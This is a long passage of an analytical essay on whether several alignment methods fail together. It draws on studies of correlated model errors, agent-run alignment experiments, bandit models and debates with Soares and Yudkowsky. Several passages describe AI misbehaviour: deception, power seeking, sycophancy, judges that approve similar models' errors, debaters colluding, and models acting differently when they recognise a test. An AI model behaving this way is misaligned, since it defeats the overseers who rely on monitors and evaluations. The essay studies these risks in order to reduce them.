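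A score of 0 means two models agree as often as independent ones would, and a higher score means they make more similar mistakes. Among 130 models, similarity between models from different developers rose with accuracy. This trend was stronger among models fine-tuned to follow instructions. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so the varying difficulty that Eckhardt and Lee describe doesn't seem to explain much of the trend.

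Goel and colleagues then asked nine models to judge the answers of 39 others without seeing the correct answers. Judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, one large Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the smaller Qwen model got 41% right and the Llama model got 51%.

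This points to a weakness that Dung and Mai's list doesn't clearly include. They worry that two AI systems might collude, but a judge with the same blind spots as the model it supervises can approve bad behavior without colluding, so preventing the two from communicating wouldn't help.

The same study contains the most encouraging evidence for complementarity. Goel and colleagues paired four weak supervisors with three stronger students on 15 language tasks. Students improved more when their mistakes differed more from their supervisor's. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, and −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy.

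They also compared each student with a copy of the strong model trained on correct answers. On questions that the weak supervisor got right and this copy got wrong, the student was right 42% of the time. So the weak supervisor had apparently passed on something that the strong model would otherwise have missed.

On average, the weak supervisor was right 79.2% of the time and the well-taught strong model 86.3% of the time. At least one of them was right 89.2% of the time, so both were wrong 10.8% of the time. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong about 2.8% of the time. This comparison is rough, and part of the difference may come from averaging over easy and hard tasks, but a developer would face the same mixture. The weaker model did add some correct answers, but far fewer than it would have if the errors were independent.

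Both studies have important limits. They mainly use multiple-choice questions about knowledge and reasoning, and answering these is quite different from judging whether an AI is behaving safely. They also compare models rather than methods, which are what Dung and Mai compare. Two methods could fail in different conditions even if developers applied them to the same model.

Goel and colleagues mention a case that directly concerns methods. Some researchers proposed complementing refusal training, which teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests, with "unlearning", which is meant to remove dangerous knowledge from the model. In 2024, Łucki and colleagues found that unlearning worked much like refusal training. If so, combining the two might offer much less protection than a developer would expect from methods that sound so different.

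### Does one training method suit every problem?

A unitary approach would be more attractive if one training method were best against every kind of misbehavior. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) provide some evidence on this in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They used agents based on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 to invent and test training methods for ten alignment failures. These failures are kinds of misbehavior, such as deception, power seeking and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), not failure modes in Dung and Mai's sense.

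For each failure, five agents worked in parallel to improve a small open model on three to five benchmarks. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one processor. Scores measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result each method closed. The researchers combined the benchmark scores with a geometric mean, so a method that made no progress on one benchmark scored zero overall. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

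The agents proposed 1,601 methods, and the dominant type of training varied by failure. On sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. On power seeking, 95% used preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of answers to favor one over the other. On jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training), the agents combined fine-tuning with changes to an internal direction associated with refusal.

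This is some evidence against a single best method, but it is weaker than it looks. The percentages describe what the agents proposed, and the agents largely followed the existing literature on each problem, though on two failures they switched to preference optimization once it performed better. The target models also differed between failures, with a Qwen model for sycophancy and a Llama model for power-seeking, so some of the variation could come from the models. The main experiments didn't test the method that worked best on one failure on the other nine.

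Two additional experiments avoid most of these problems. Chen and colleagues had agents train a 32-billion-parameter model and a 72-billion-parameter model for a week each. This time they scored ten kinds of misbehavior together, and the list was somewhat different. An AI auditor held difficult conversations with each trained model, and an AI judge rated the model's behavior from 1 to 10, where lower is safer. The average score fell from 6.20 to 4.92 for the smaller model and from 6.54 to 4.30 for the larger one.

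Many submissions improved all ten scores at once, including 141 of the 227 for the larger model, so fixing one kind of misbehavior didn't usually require making another worse. This supports the hope that a single training recipe can cover many problems. However, the best accepted recipe for the smaller model closed only 9% of the gap on helping with harmful tasks, compared with 54% on sexual content. Another recipe did better on nine of the ten measures, but the researchers rejected it because the model became more likely to refuse harmless requests.

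In a third experiment, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 but could not change the training method. The model trained on the agent's best mixture, about 2,400 examples, scored 65% on the audit, while the released model scored 72% after Anthropic's full alignment training. One method with well-chosen data therefore came within seven points of the full training, although the early version had already received some alignment-related training. But Chen and colleagues report overall scores, which don't show whether the two models failed in the same conversations. If they failed in different ones, their training methods might still be complementary.

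### Combinations and narrow fixes

The sycophancy experiments provide more direct evidence about combining methods. Chen and colleagues repeated the search while restricting the kind of training the agents could use. When the agents could use only ordinary fine-tuning, with any data, the best method closed 4.5% of the gap. Allowing the model to also learn from a frozen copy of itself raised this to 18.7%. With no restrictions, the best method closed 26.4%. It also used activation steering, a form of representation engineering, to make the frozen copy a less sycophantic teacher.

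Each figure comes from a single search, so the exact differences are uncertain. If they hold up, they show synergy more than coverage of each other's failures, because steering improved the teacher and the model then learned from it. Neither technique had to catch cases that the other missed. A funder who treats them as separate layers of protection could easily misjudge what each contributes.

The experiments also show that a successful fix can be narrow. In one search, agents tried to stop a model from obeying malicious instructions hidden in the text it was processing, and they were scored on a single benchmark. The winning method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other benchmarks for the same problem, it closed 2% of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other. A developer who tested two methods only on the benchmarks their creators designed them for could therefore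 be very wrong about which conditions each one covers.

Different researchers can also arrive at similar methods. The best human and agent proposals for reducing deception both trained the model to stick to its own honest answers under pressure. The proposals differed mainly in how they selected and arranged the training examples. Like Eckhardt and Lee's separately written programs, the two methods will probably fail on many of the same cases.

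In an experiment on jailbreaks, Chen and colleagues gave some teams of five agents five different human proposals, gave other teams one shared proposal, and gave a third group none. The teams with five proposals began with a wider range of methods, but the difference disappeared within about 20 attempts, and their final scores were no better. Because the researchers scored each method separately, this is evidence about how to search for a good method, but it can't show whether a varied set of finished methods would protect better than one.

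### The missing measurement

None of these studies measures how often two training methods fail together, even in small models. To measure this, researchers could train one copy of a model with the first method, another with the second and a third with both, and then give all three the same test cases. Comparing the first two copies would show how often both methods fail on the same cases. The third is necessary because the methods might help or disrupt each other when combined.

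Chen and colleagues' experiments come close to what is needed, since the agents applied many methods to the same model and used the same benchmarks. But the benchmarks have only around 200 examples each. If two methods each failed on 10% of cases, we would expect about two joint failures in 200 cases if the failures were independent, and about seven if their correlation were 0.3. A test of this size could therefore detect a strong overlap between common failures, but it would provide almost no evidence about the rare failures that matter most for catastrophic risk.

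A result from small models also might not carry over to highly capable ones. Early deception and collusion may rarely occur in a model with two billion parameters, and a more capable model might recognize the test and behave differently. Chen and colleagues rejected larger models that showed more awareness of being tested than they had before training, but this only works if the model reveals that awareness.

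Using AI agents to do the research would make large comparisons much cheaper, but it adds another possible reason for methods to fail together. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Bowkis and colleagues, argues that automated alignment research could look convincing and still contain systematic errors that both people and AI agents miss. If agents based on one model invent two methods, write the tests and judge the results, a single misunderstanding could make both methods fail and hide the failures.

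## Whether bandit models can treat combinations as options

To measure how often two methods fail together, researchers would have to test combinations as well as single methods. A defender of the bandit model could reply that this is still a bandit problem, only with more arms. If each arm is a bundle, meaning a combination of methods treated as one option, the best bundle is the single best arm.

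### Bundles as arms

Treating each bundle of methods as one arm is a good reply to the objection that bandit models assume one arm per pull, because each pull then applies one bundle. Methods A, B and C, which succeed in 80%, 70% and 40% of conditions, make seven bundles: three single methods, three pairs and the full set. A developer who can use only two methods would succeed in 100% of conditions with either A and C or B and C, so a community that settled on either pair would have done as well as it could. Bundles can also represent synergy and interference, because a bundle's score measures how well its members work together.

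The unitary model then becomes a special case. Suppose each method costs the equivalent of 15 percentage points of success. A alone is worth 65 points after costs, and A and C together are worth 70, so the best arm is a pair. If each method costs 25 points, A alone is worth 55 and the pair only 50, so the best arm is a single method. The bandit model allows either result. It does need some cost, budget limit or interference, because otherwise no combination could beat using every method and there would be nothing to search for.

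If each combination of methods is an arm, the number of arms grows quickly as methods are added. Dung and Mai's seven methods make 21 pairs and 127 combinations of any size, including single methods. Ten methods make 1,023, and 20 make more than a million. Some combinations are impossible. If debate, iterated amplification and Scientist AI could each be used only alone, 18 of the 127 would remain. If all 127 were possible and each worked about 90% of the time, measuring one success rate with a standard error of one percentage point would take about 900 trials. Testing the seven methods individually would then take about 6,300 trials, and testing all 127 combinations would take about 114,300.

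Because bundles share members, evidence about RLHF is evidence about all 64 of the 127 bundles that include it. This makes learning faster, but it also rules out the standard solution to bandit problems. When arms are independent, a player does best by giving each one a score, called its Gittins index, based only on that arm's own record, and always playing the arm with the highest score. Francetich and Kreps (2019), in *Choosing a Good Toolkit, II*, explain why this fails for a manager who hires teams on probation. She may learn something about similar candidates from one candidate's work, and two teams with a common member are related even if the candidates themselves have nothing in common. An optimal strategy still exists in theory, but outside special cases nobody can practically compute it once there are about four candidates.

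### Which layer did the work?

How much a developer learns from using a bundle of methods depends on what she can observe. *Combinatorial Multi-Armed Bandit and Its Extension to Probabilistically Triggered Arms* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2014) distinguishes "bandit" feedback, in which a player sees only the final reward, from "semi-bandit" feedback, in which she also sees the outcome of each arm she played. If the arms are methods, a developer with bandit feedback sees only how the whole bundle performed, while one with semi-bandit feedback also sees how each method in it performed.

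Suppose a developer uses A and C together and sees no failures. A might cover eight conditions and C the other two, or one method might work everywhere while the other does nothing. If she gets feedback only on the whole combination, she can't tell which is true without removing a method, which might make the system unsafe. The better a combination works, the less she can learn from its results about each method, because only a total failure gives definite information about all of them.

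Some protections leave separate records, which show whether a monitor raised an alarm or a sandbox blocked a connection. The effects of training methods are harder to separate. If RLHF and RLAIF have both changed the same network, there is no record of what each would have done alone.

The order of the layers also affects what the developer learns. If C acts only when A has failed, she observes C only in conditions 9 and 10, where it always works. She doesn't learn that C succeeds in just 40% of all conditions, but she does learn what it adds to A, which is more useful to her.

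### Learning one method at a time

Now suppose a community tries A, B and C separately and mostly uses whichever has the best record. After ten trials of each, typical records would be eight, seven and four successes. C looks much worse, so they drop it. They need about 150 trials each of A and B before the gap between those two is twice its standard error. They eventually settle on A, which is the best method used alone, but they never learn that C works in both conditions where A fails.

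This community couldn't learn how well A and C work together simply by testing C more. Even if they knew that C succeeds exactly 40% of the time, it might succeed everywhere A fails or only where A also succeeds, so the success rate of the pair could be anywhere from 80% to 100%. Zollman's sparse networks and stubborn scientists keep a neglected method in use for longer, but here that would only give a more accurate estimate of C's own success rate. To learn the pair's rate, they would have to record the condition in which each trial took place, or try the methods together.

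A learner that tries pairs has a much easier task. A and B together fail in one trial out of five, and the other two pairs never fail. The chance that A and B would get through 20 trials without a failure is about 1%, so 20 trials of each pair would usually be enough to rule out the pair A and B.

A learner could still get stuck. Suppose she expects 90% from A and B and only 75% from any pair that includes C. She uses A and B, sees their success rate settle at 80%, and still prefers them. If she gets feedback only on the pair, she might never try C. If she gets feedback on each member, she will notice that A works 80% of the time by itself and that B never succeeds when A fails. A and C can't do worse than A alone unless they interfere with each other, so she has little to lose by replacing B with C. In an ordinary bandit problem with independent arms, her experience with A and B would have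 taught her nothing about A and C.

### Choosing a toolkit

Francetich and Kreps studied a very similar problem. In their main example, a decision maker chooses a set of tools each day, pays rent on each one, and receives the value of whichever tool proves most useful that day. This resembles defense in depth, where one working layer is enough.

They show how she can go wrong with only two tools. One is always worth 5. The other is worth 10 on some days and 1 on the rest, and each costs 1 to rent. She is 90% sure that the second tool is worth 10 on only one day in ten, but there is a 10% chance that it is worth 10 on nine days in ten. Her expected payoffs for the day are:

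| Toolkit | If the second tool is usually poor | If it is usually good | Her expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady tool | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Variable tool | 0.9 | 8.1 | 1.62 |
| Both | 3.5 | 7.5 | 3.9 |

If she considers only today's payoff, she takes the steady tool. She already knew it was worth 5, so she learns nothing from using it and makes the same choice every day, even though there is a 10% chance that a toolkit worth twice as much is available.

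Taking both tools for one day would lower her expected value that day by only 0.1. There is an 18% chance that the variable tool would be worth 10 that day, and she would then think it equally likely to be usually good or usually poor. In that case, both tools together would be worth 5.5 a day to her instead of 4. On average, the experiment would therefore gain her 0.27 on every later day, so she would make up the initial loss almost immediately.

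Francetich and Kreps also simulated choices among four tools, each worth about 15 on days when it was useful and about 1 on other days. They compared six decision rules, running each version 10,000 times per rule. In one version, exactly one tool was useful each day, so the decision maker could learn about the other tools from the ones they used. When future payoffs mattered most, five of the six rules found the best toolkit in every run within 450 days.

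In the other version, the tools were independent, and the only way to learn about a tool was to take it. A rule that considered only the day's payoff did much worse here. It usually settled on one or two tools, and if those were good, their success strengthened the case for using only them. Another rule also took all four tools occasionally, but less often over time. It is guaranteed to learn how good the tools are eventually, but after 450 days it still hadn't chosen the best toolkit in about 38% of runs when tools cost 2 each and about 51% when they cost 3.

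The most reliable rule overall estimated how much today's results would improve a final choice tomorrow. It came first or second among the feasible rules in all 12 scenarios, although it can get stuck too. In the two-tool example, it would never test the variable tool if the decision maker began 99% sure that the tool was usually poor.

They remark that a cheap tool that is useless for the job might reveal how valuable all the other tools are, which seems especially relevant to safety research. Several of the rules would never select such a tool, because it isn't part of the best toolkit under any hypothesis. A test that shows which layer prevented an accident is similar, since it protects nobody directly but makes it much easier to choose the layers. Still, these results concern one decision maker who knows the possible hypotheses and updates correctly on evidence, and a research community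 has neither advantage.

### Algorithms built for bundles

Computer scientists have developed algorithms that scale to many more bundles. Chen, Wang and colleagues point out that if the player treats every bundle as an ordinary arm, trying each one once may take too long, and she discards what she learns from each trial about the bundle's individual members.

Their algorithm keeps a record for each member instead. In round t, it takes the average result of a member that has been used T times and adds √(3 ln t / (2T)), up to a maximum total of 1. A member with 40 successes in 100 tries would count as 72% in round 1,000, and an untried member counts as 100%. A separate procedure then chooses the bundle that would be best if these optimistic figures were correct. The algorithm uses that bundle, observes how each member did and updates the records. The bonus shrinks as evidence accumulates, so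 the algorithm gives neglected members more chances without favouring bad ones indefinitely.

They prove that, if the procedure for choosing a bundle is exact, the total loss compared with always using the best bundle grows only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of rounds, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. In one of their applications, an advertiser chooses several web pages and wants each user to click on the advertisement at least once. A layered defense has the same structure, because only one layer has to succeed.

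But the proof requires that a bundle's expected reward depend only on the average results of its members. This holds if the members succeed independently, and it fails for A, B and C. If a developer ran this algorithm on the three methods and assumed independence, she would correctly learn how often each one succeeds and keep choosing A and B. That pair would be the best if the methods failed independently, but it is actually the worst. The algorithm can handle a large number of bundles, but it doesn't learn which failures overlap.

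The advertising example suggests a way around this, because each arm is a combination of one page and one user, so the advertiser learns which pages reach which users. A developer could keep a separate record for each method in each condition, which would mean 30 records for three methods and ten conditions. She could then calculate the coverage of any bundle of methods, as long as they didn't interfere with each other. But she would have to recognize the conditions, and some of the most dangerous ones, such as early deception, are dangerous partly because they are hard to recognize.

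The algorithm in Streeter and Golovin's *An Online Algorithm for Maximizing Submodular Functions* learns overlaps directly. It fills a fixed number of places in a bundle and runs a separate learner for each place. Each learner is rewarded for how much its choice adds to those already in the bundle. With two places, the first learner would come to choose A, which succeeds most often alone. The second would get nothing for choosing B and 20 points for choosing C, so it would come to choose C. Together they would find the pair A and C, which single-method learners miss.

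As the number of tasks grows, the algorithm's average result approaches at least the greedy guarantee of about 63% of the best possible value, even if an opponent fixed the sequence of tasks in advance. The guarantee requires diminishing returns, so the algorithm can still fail when methods are useful only in combination.

Streeter and Golovin tested the algorithm on programs from a 2007 competition. The programs, called solvers, try to determine whether a logical formula can be made true, and each has a time limit. The figures below are the numbers of problems solved:

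| Problems | Learned combination | Best single solver | All solvers with equal time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial | 149 | 139 | 132 |
| Random | 347 | 257 | 302 |
| Hand-crafted | 107 | 98 | 95 |

The learned combination won in all three categories. Giving every solver equal time did worse than the best single solver in two of them, so a combination can do worse than its best member when the members compete for a limited resource.

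The learning was easier than it would be in practice, though, because after each problem the algorithm received the results of all the solvers, including those it hadn't chosen. Streeter and Golovin have versions for less informative feedback, including "opaque" feedback, which reveals only how the whole bundle did, but they found that the competition had too few problems for these versions to work well. Alignment researchers may have the same difficulty, since serious failures are rare and cases where several methods fail together are even rarer.

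### Research that pays off only in combination

The toolkit models let someone use several options at once. Researchers can also combine options over time, because the results of earlier studies remain available. *Complementary Information and Learning Traps* (Liang and Mu, 2018) studies a sequence of researchers who each choose one source of information, publish the result and make a prediction. The paper uses "complementary" as economists do, to mean that sources make each other more informative, not that they cover different conditions.

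In their example, researchers want to know a quantity ω and can choose from three sources. Each source includes random noise with variance 1, written ε, and b is an unknown bias:

- Source 1 gives 3ω + b + ε.
- Source 2 gives b + ε.
- Source 3 gives ω + ε.

Sources 1 and 2 together give a better estimate of ω than source 3. Subtracting a result of source 2 from a result of source 1 removes the bias and leaves 3ω plus noise with variance 2. Dividing by 3 gives an estimate of ω with variance 2/9, while the average of two results from source 3 has variance 1/2. The pair therefore provides information 2.25 times as fast as source 3.

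However, a researcher who cares only about her own prediction might never use it. If the uncertainty about b has variance v and is unrelated to ω, one result from source 1 estimates ω with variance (v + 1)/9, which is worse than one from source 3 whenever v is above 8. Source 2 by itself provides no information about ω. She therefore chooses source 3, which leaves v unchanged, so every later researcher has the same reason to choose it. Liang and Mu call this a learning trap.

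This trap differs from the one in Zollman's model in that no one has bad luck, everyone sees all the results, and nobody is mistaken about how the sources work. Changing who communicates with whom would therefore not help. Adding options can even make things worse, because without source 3 the researchers would have used the efficient pair.

Liang and Mu prove that traps of this kind are possible when some set of sources answers the question without resolving all the other unknowns. Once researchers settle on such a set, they can keep undervaluing any source whose meaning depends on what they haven't learned. A set can be the community's final choice, for some initial beliefs, only if replacing any single source with another would make it less informative. The best set may differ from it in two or more sources, in which case researchers can't reach it by replacing just one. The 2026 paper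 *All Substitution Is Local* explains the same traps by where researchers' beliefs lie relative to the threshold for changing a decision. A source that couldn't move their beliefs past that threshold by itself may look worthless even if it could do so together with another.

Somebody could get researchers out of this situation by providing enough free information of the neglected kinds, or by rewarding researchers for predictions based on many periods of work. In the example, one free result from source 2 would be enough, because it would reduce the variance of b below 1, making source 1 the best choice for the next researcher.

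Work on the systematic errors of human raters might be a comparable case in alignment. Knowing how raters err doesn't make any model safer by itself, but it could make every later study that relies on their ratings more informative. If each project had to improve safety immediately, researchers might keep choosing methods that avoid the problem. The losses in Liang and Mu's example are modest, though, because ω never changes, so even trapped researchers eventually learn it. If the quantity of interest changes over time, as the behavior of successive AI systems presumably does, the lasting loss can be much larger.

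### When only the best result counts

Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins (2026), in *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes*, show that people left to themselves usually explore too little, even when a single success is all they need. In their model, agents arrive one after another, see everything that happened before, and each make a fixed number of choices between two arms whose success rates they don't know. An agent's payoff can be the sum of her results, the worst result or the best result, minus a small penalty for each try.

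If each arm always gave the same result, an agent who had two choices and cared only about the better result would try both arms, and everyone after her would know which was better. With random results, there is always some chance that the agents abandon the better arm after it fails a few times. The next agent may see that even a success on her first try wouldn't make that arm look better than the other, so she doesn't try it. Her successors have the same evidence and reach the same conclusion. For some initial beliefs, two failures are enough for this to happen. The total loss then grows in proportion to the number of agents, for any fixed number of choices per agent.

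This model comes close to a layered defense, but it leaves out the reason for having different layers. Once the agents know both success rates, they should use only the better arm. Suppose the arms succeed 60% and 50% of the time. Each try is independent, even on the same arm, so using the better arm twice gives at least one success 84% of the time, while using each once gives 80%. In the example with A, B and C, by contrast, trying A twice in condition 9 would fail both times. A payoff that counts only the best result therefore makes variety valuable only if the options fail in different conditions.

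### What carries over to networks

Bandit models can still apply when alignment methods complement each other, because a combination of methods can be treated as a single arm, or option. People who always choose the combination that currently looks best can settle on one too early, just as they can with individual methods. Some exploration therefore still seems necessary.

The models above don't support results about communication, because none of them includes a network of people who see only some of each other's results. In the network models, people use one option at a time, both in *Temporal Network Epistemology* (2022), where agents choose between two theories, and in the earlier model by Weatherall and O'Connor. A brief search found no network model whose arms are bundles that share members, but it didn't cover models in which people recombine parts of each other's solutions.

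It is hard to guess what such a model would show. In Zollman's simulations, dense networks do badly because once everyone abandons a method after unlucky results, nobody corrects the low estimate of it. If that method also belonged to a bundle still in use, and people had feedback on each member, they would continue to improve the estimate, and dense communication might do much less harm. The differences between bundles may also be large, like the 20 points in the example, and Rosenstock and her colleagues found that sparse networks had no advantage once methods differed by a few points.

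Other features could make early agreement more harmful. There are many more combinations to try than single methods, and if feedback covers only the whole combination, a community might credit the wrong method for a success and carry that mistake into every later combination. A sparse network could then help by letting different groups test different combinations, but it could also hurt if one group knows where method A fails, another knows where method C works, and they never compare results.

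A simulation could test this with fairly little effort. It would put Zollman's scientists in a cycle and in a complete network, let them choose among the seven bundles of A, B and C with a penalty for each method included, and run both networks with each kind of feedback. Without such a simulation or a proof, the advantage of sparse networks in choosing between two single methods is not a reason to limit communication among people choosing combinations.

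## Whether diversity serves search or complementarity

A community that chooses among combinations of methods still has to find the best combination. The search for good methods and the need for complementary ones therefore usually go together, but two thought experiments separate them.

### An oracle and a perfect method

Having diverse alignment methods can be useful for coverage even when it is no longer useful for search. Suppose a developer has a complete and correct table of the conditions in which each method works, but doesn't know which condition she will face. She has nothing left to search for. If her methods are A, B and C from the earlier example, she can stop all work on B, because it never works where both A and C fail. But she still needs C as well as A, because knowing that A fails in conditions 9 and 10 doesn't make A any safer there.

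Suppose that one method never fails, but nobody knows which one. Researchers should study many candidates, and developers should use several in the meantime. Once somebody identifies the perfect method, the others can't add safety, so diversity is no longer worthwhile.

Eliezer Yudkowsky uses a similar image in *AGI Ruin*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of very capable AI. He writes that if we had a textbook from a hundred years in the future with all the simple ideas that really work, we could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He compares this to the history of neural networks. Most early networks used sigmoids, a complicated function that transmits training signals badly through many layers. Researchers took decades to discover and adopt the ReLU, which just replaces negative numbers with zero.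 It works much better, and a network that uses it doesn't need sigmoids as a backup.

In practice, researchers couldn't be certain that they had found a perfect method, because a method that hasn't failed yet might still fail later. Suppose they are 99% sure that their method is perfect, and think that if they are wrong it fails one time in ten. The chance that it fails on its next use is then 0.1%. With an independent backup that fails one time in ten, the chance that both fail is 0.01%, so the backup might be worth keeping long after the discovery.

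The two reasons for diversity can also look identical before anyone knows which methods work. Suppose methods X and Y each have a 50% chance of keeping a system safe, and using both always keeps it safe. It may be that one always works and the other never does, in which case a single trial that reveals which one works makes the other unnecessary. Or X may work in half of all conditions and Y in the other half, in which case both will still be needed after any number of trials. A developer who knows only that two methods are better than one can't tell whether she will always need both.

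### The argument for keeping several methods

The argument for lasting diversity has three premises:

1. No single method will be reliable enough.
2. The available methods don't fail together too often.
3. Developers can combine the methods at a bearable cost.

If all three premises are true, developers should keep several methods in use. The evidence on shared failures doesn't settle the premise about correlation, because nobody has measured how often two training methods fail together. The premises about reliability and cost are easier to assess.

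*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) supports the premise about reliability by arguing that nobody can generally guarantee alignment in all the conditions a deployed system might meet, because training, verification and runtime safeguards each leave important failure modes open. Guaranteed Safe AI, a 2024 proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues, would combine a world model, a safety specification and a verifier to produce quantitative guarantees, which hold only if the specification and world model are right.

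*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* argues that rare failures add up when people use a system very often, so a method without a guarantee may need another alongside it even if it rarely fails. For example, a method that fails once in a million uses has about a 63% chance of failing at least once in a million independent uses. With a second, independent layer that fails once in a thousand uses, the chance that both fail on the same use at least once in those million uses is about 0.1%.

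However, the most general reasons for doubting single methods also suggest that methods will fail together. In one of the paper's examples, someone asks a model to build a secure chat application and forbids it to attack software. The model finds an unknown flaw in a widely used cryptographic library and avoids one of the library's functions in an unusual way. This follows its instructions but may show other people where the flaw is. Any method that only teaches the model to follow those instructions would allow this, so adding another such method wouldn't help. Similarly, Dung and Mai cite a 2025 paper in which Arvan claims to prove that perfect alignment is impossible. If the proof is correct, it applies to every method, but it doesn't show whether they fail in different places. Defense in depth is better supported by specific weaknesses that affect some methods but not others, such as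 human raters who are easy to fool.

*Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) predicts that no single brilliant idea will solve AI safety, and that there will be no clear gap between the time when AI can do expert-level AI research by itself and the time when companies widely deploy powerful AI agents. The prediction about timing matters even if researchers eventually find a perfect method, because developers will have to use imperfect methods to protect any powerful systems they deploy before then.

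Whether a sacrifice is acceptable depends on who has to make it. Dung and Mai point out that the world could avoid catastrophe by building only AI no stronger than that of 2010, but hardly anyone would accept the loss. They think private companies are unlikely to adopt Scientist AI or iterated amplification, because companies that did so would risk falling behind, while publicly funded projects might be under less competitive pressure.

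Cost also limits how many methods are worth combining. Suppose a catastrophe would be 10,000 times as bad as the cost of one layer, and each layer independently fails 10% of the time. The first layer saves an expected 9,000 times its cost, the second 900 times, the third 90 times and the fourth nine times. A fifth would save only 0.9 times its cost, so the developer should stop at four. The remaining expected loss would be about the cost of one layer. If one in ten of each layer's failures came from a cause that disabled all of them, she should still stop at four, but the remaining expected loss would be about 100 times the cost of a layer. It would then be worth spending a great deal to remove the common cause.

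A developer can therefore easily satisfy the premise about cost by combining a few cheap methods. But the cheapest methods to combine include RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalization, whose known weaknesses overlap heavily, so those three probably don't satisfy the premise about correlation.

### From using many methods to researching many

Even if all three premises are true, they support using several methods, which doesn't by itself mean that researchers should work on several. The owner of a building may want both sprinklers and fire doors without wanting to fund research on either. Similarly, if RLHF needed no further research, developers could keep using it while all the research money went to one other method. Conversely, a funder who wants only one method in the end might have to study ten to find it.

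An alignment method that needs no further research for one generation of models may need a lot for the next, though. Dung and Mai expect RLHF, for example, to break down once a model's abilities are far enough beyond human ones.

It also matters how quickly research on a method pays off. Suppose that spending x on a method lowers its failure rate to e^(−x), so that each unit of money removes about 63% of the failures that remain. If two such methods fail independently, spending x on one and y on the other gives:

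chance that both fail = e^(−x) × e^(−y) = e^(−(x + y))

Only the total spent matters, so a funder would get the same result by splitting the money or spending it all on one method. She should split it if, instead, early work on a method removes a larger share of failures than later work does. She should concentrate on one method if a method is useless until people have worked on it for years. The premises about reliability, correlation and cost don't determine which of these is true of alignment research.

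Developing several methods also does not require several research groups. Dung and Mai cite Paul Christiano as the lead author of a 2017 paper on RLHF and a 2018 paper on iterated amplification, and those two methods share only one listed failure mode. A single group might build the same mistaken assumption into everything it makes, which is a reason to have someone else check its work, but having a separate group for each method is only one way to do that.

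### The view that alignment has one central difficulty

Some researchers think most of this variety fails to address the main problem. In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022), Nate Soares of MIRI argues that at some point an AI's abilities will begin to work well far outside the situations it was trained on, while its alignment will not. He calls this the "sharp left turn". He compares it to human evolution, which selected people for having descendants but produced people who invented birth control.

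Soares asks how each of several research plans would deal with this. One plan is to train AI systems to be truthful. He replies that nobody knows how to keep a highly capable AI aimed at anything, even something as simple as making as much diamond as possible, and that truth is much harder to define than diamond. Another plan is to divide the work among narrow AI services. He expects these would either be too weak to matter or include one system capable enough to raise the same problem. He endorses interpretability research, but thinks it would solve the central problem only if it succeeded far beyond what the field seems to be aiming for. Most of these exchanges are imaginary dialogues, and Soares warns that he may have misunderstood the people in them.

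Soares compares the field to pandemic specialists who put most of their effort into getting people to eat healthier food. In an earlier post, *A central AI alignment problem*, he complained that almost nobody works on the technical obstacles that seem most central to him, such as how to aim an AI at all.

Yudkowsky's version includes separate objections to RLHF, to some uses of representation engineering and to debate. In RLHF, human raters make systematic errors, and a model trained on their judgments would learn those errors. If developers use representation engineering to train a model against a detector of bad thoughts, they partly reward bad thoughts that are harder to detect. In debate, sufficiently intelligent AI systems may cooperate instead of opposing each other. But he also expects that a rapid gain in ability could break, at about the same time, many of the properties that alignment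 depends on, and that people would not survive to try again. The methods would then fail together even though their weaknesses differ.

In the common-cause model, this means that c is large, but not that there is one simple solution. Yudkowsky thinks that intelligence has a relatively simple core but that alignment does not. He and Soares predict in their 2025 book, which Lawfare quotes, that everyone will die if anyone builds artificial superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding.

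Soares doubts the main hypothesis of one research agenda but thinks the agenda attacks the real problem. He writes that if he could say the same of about a hundred fairly uncorrelated agendas, he would start to think the odds might be good. If each of 100 agendas had an independent 3% chance of success, there would be about a 95% chance that at least one succeeded. If they all relied on one assumption with a 3% chance of being true, that chance would be at most 3%. Diversity serves search here, because one success might be enough to overcome the problem. Soares adds that overcoming it is necessary but not sufficient, so other lines of work would still be needed.

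A funder can give Soares's priorities some weight without being convinced by him. Suppose she thinks a central difficulty might defeat every current method, but that if it doesn't exist, she has three independent layers that each fail 10% of the time. She can pay for a fourth layer of the same quality or for an agenda with a 1% chance of solving the central difficulty. The agenda reduces the risk more if she thinks the difficulty is at least about 8% likely to exist. If each layer failed 30% of the time, that threshold would be about 65%. So the case for working on a problem that would defeat every layer is stronger when the ordinary layers are more reliable. The weak point in this calculation is the 1%, since nobody knows how likely such an agenda is to succeed.

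### What each side would accept as evidence

Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world, has published an essay calling such predictions unfalsifiable. *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom* reprints the text with comments. The company has an obvious interest in making this charge, but it is reasonable to raise it against Soares, who says he doesn't expect much more advance evidence than there already is. Critics have told him they will change their minds if it proves strangely hard to get language models to answer ethical questions. He replies that his view never implied this would be hard.

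Good behavior from current models is therefore weak evidence for either side. Suppose alignment methods in fairly weak systems are 90% likely to keep failing separately if Soares is right and 95% likely if he is wrong. An undecided observer who saw them fail separately would become only about 51% confident that he is wrong. If she instead saw them all fail together after a model's abilities increased, she would become about 67% confident that he is right.

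Researchers could test for such joint failures by applying several methods to copies of a model, sharply increasing the copies' abilities with further training, and checking which methods still worked. If all the methods failed at once, that would count heavily against relying on defense in depth. A good result would give Soares less reason to change his mind, because the systems tested would still be too weak to be dangerous. Yudkowsky agrees that producing problems early can help, but only if researchers correctly predict which problems will matter, manage to produce them, and find solutions that also work on the real ones. He thinks this will be difficult.

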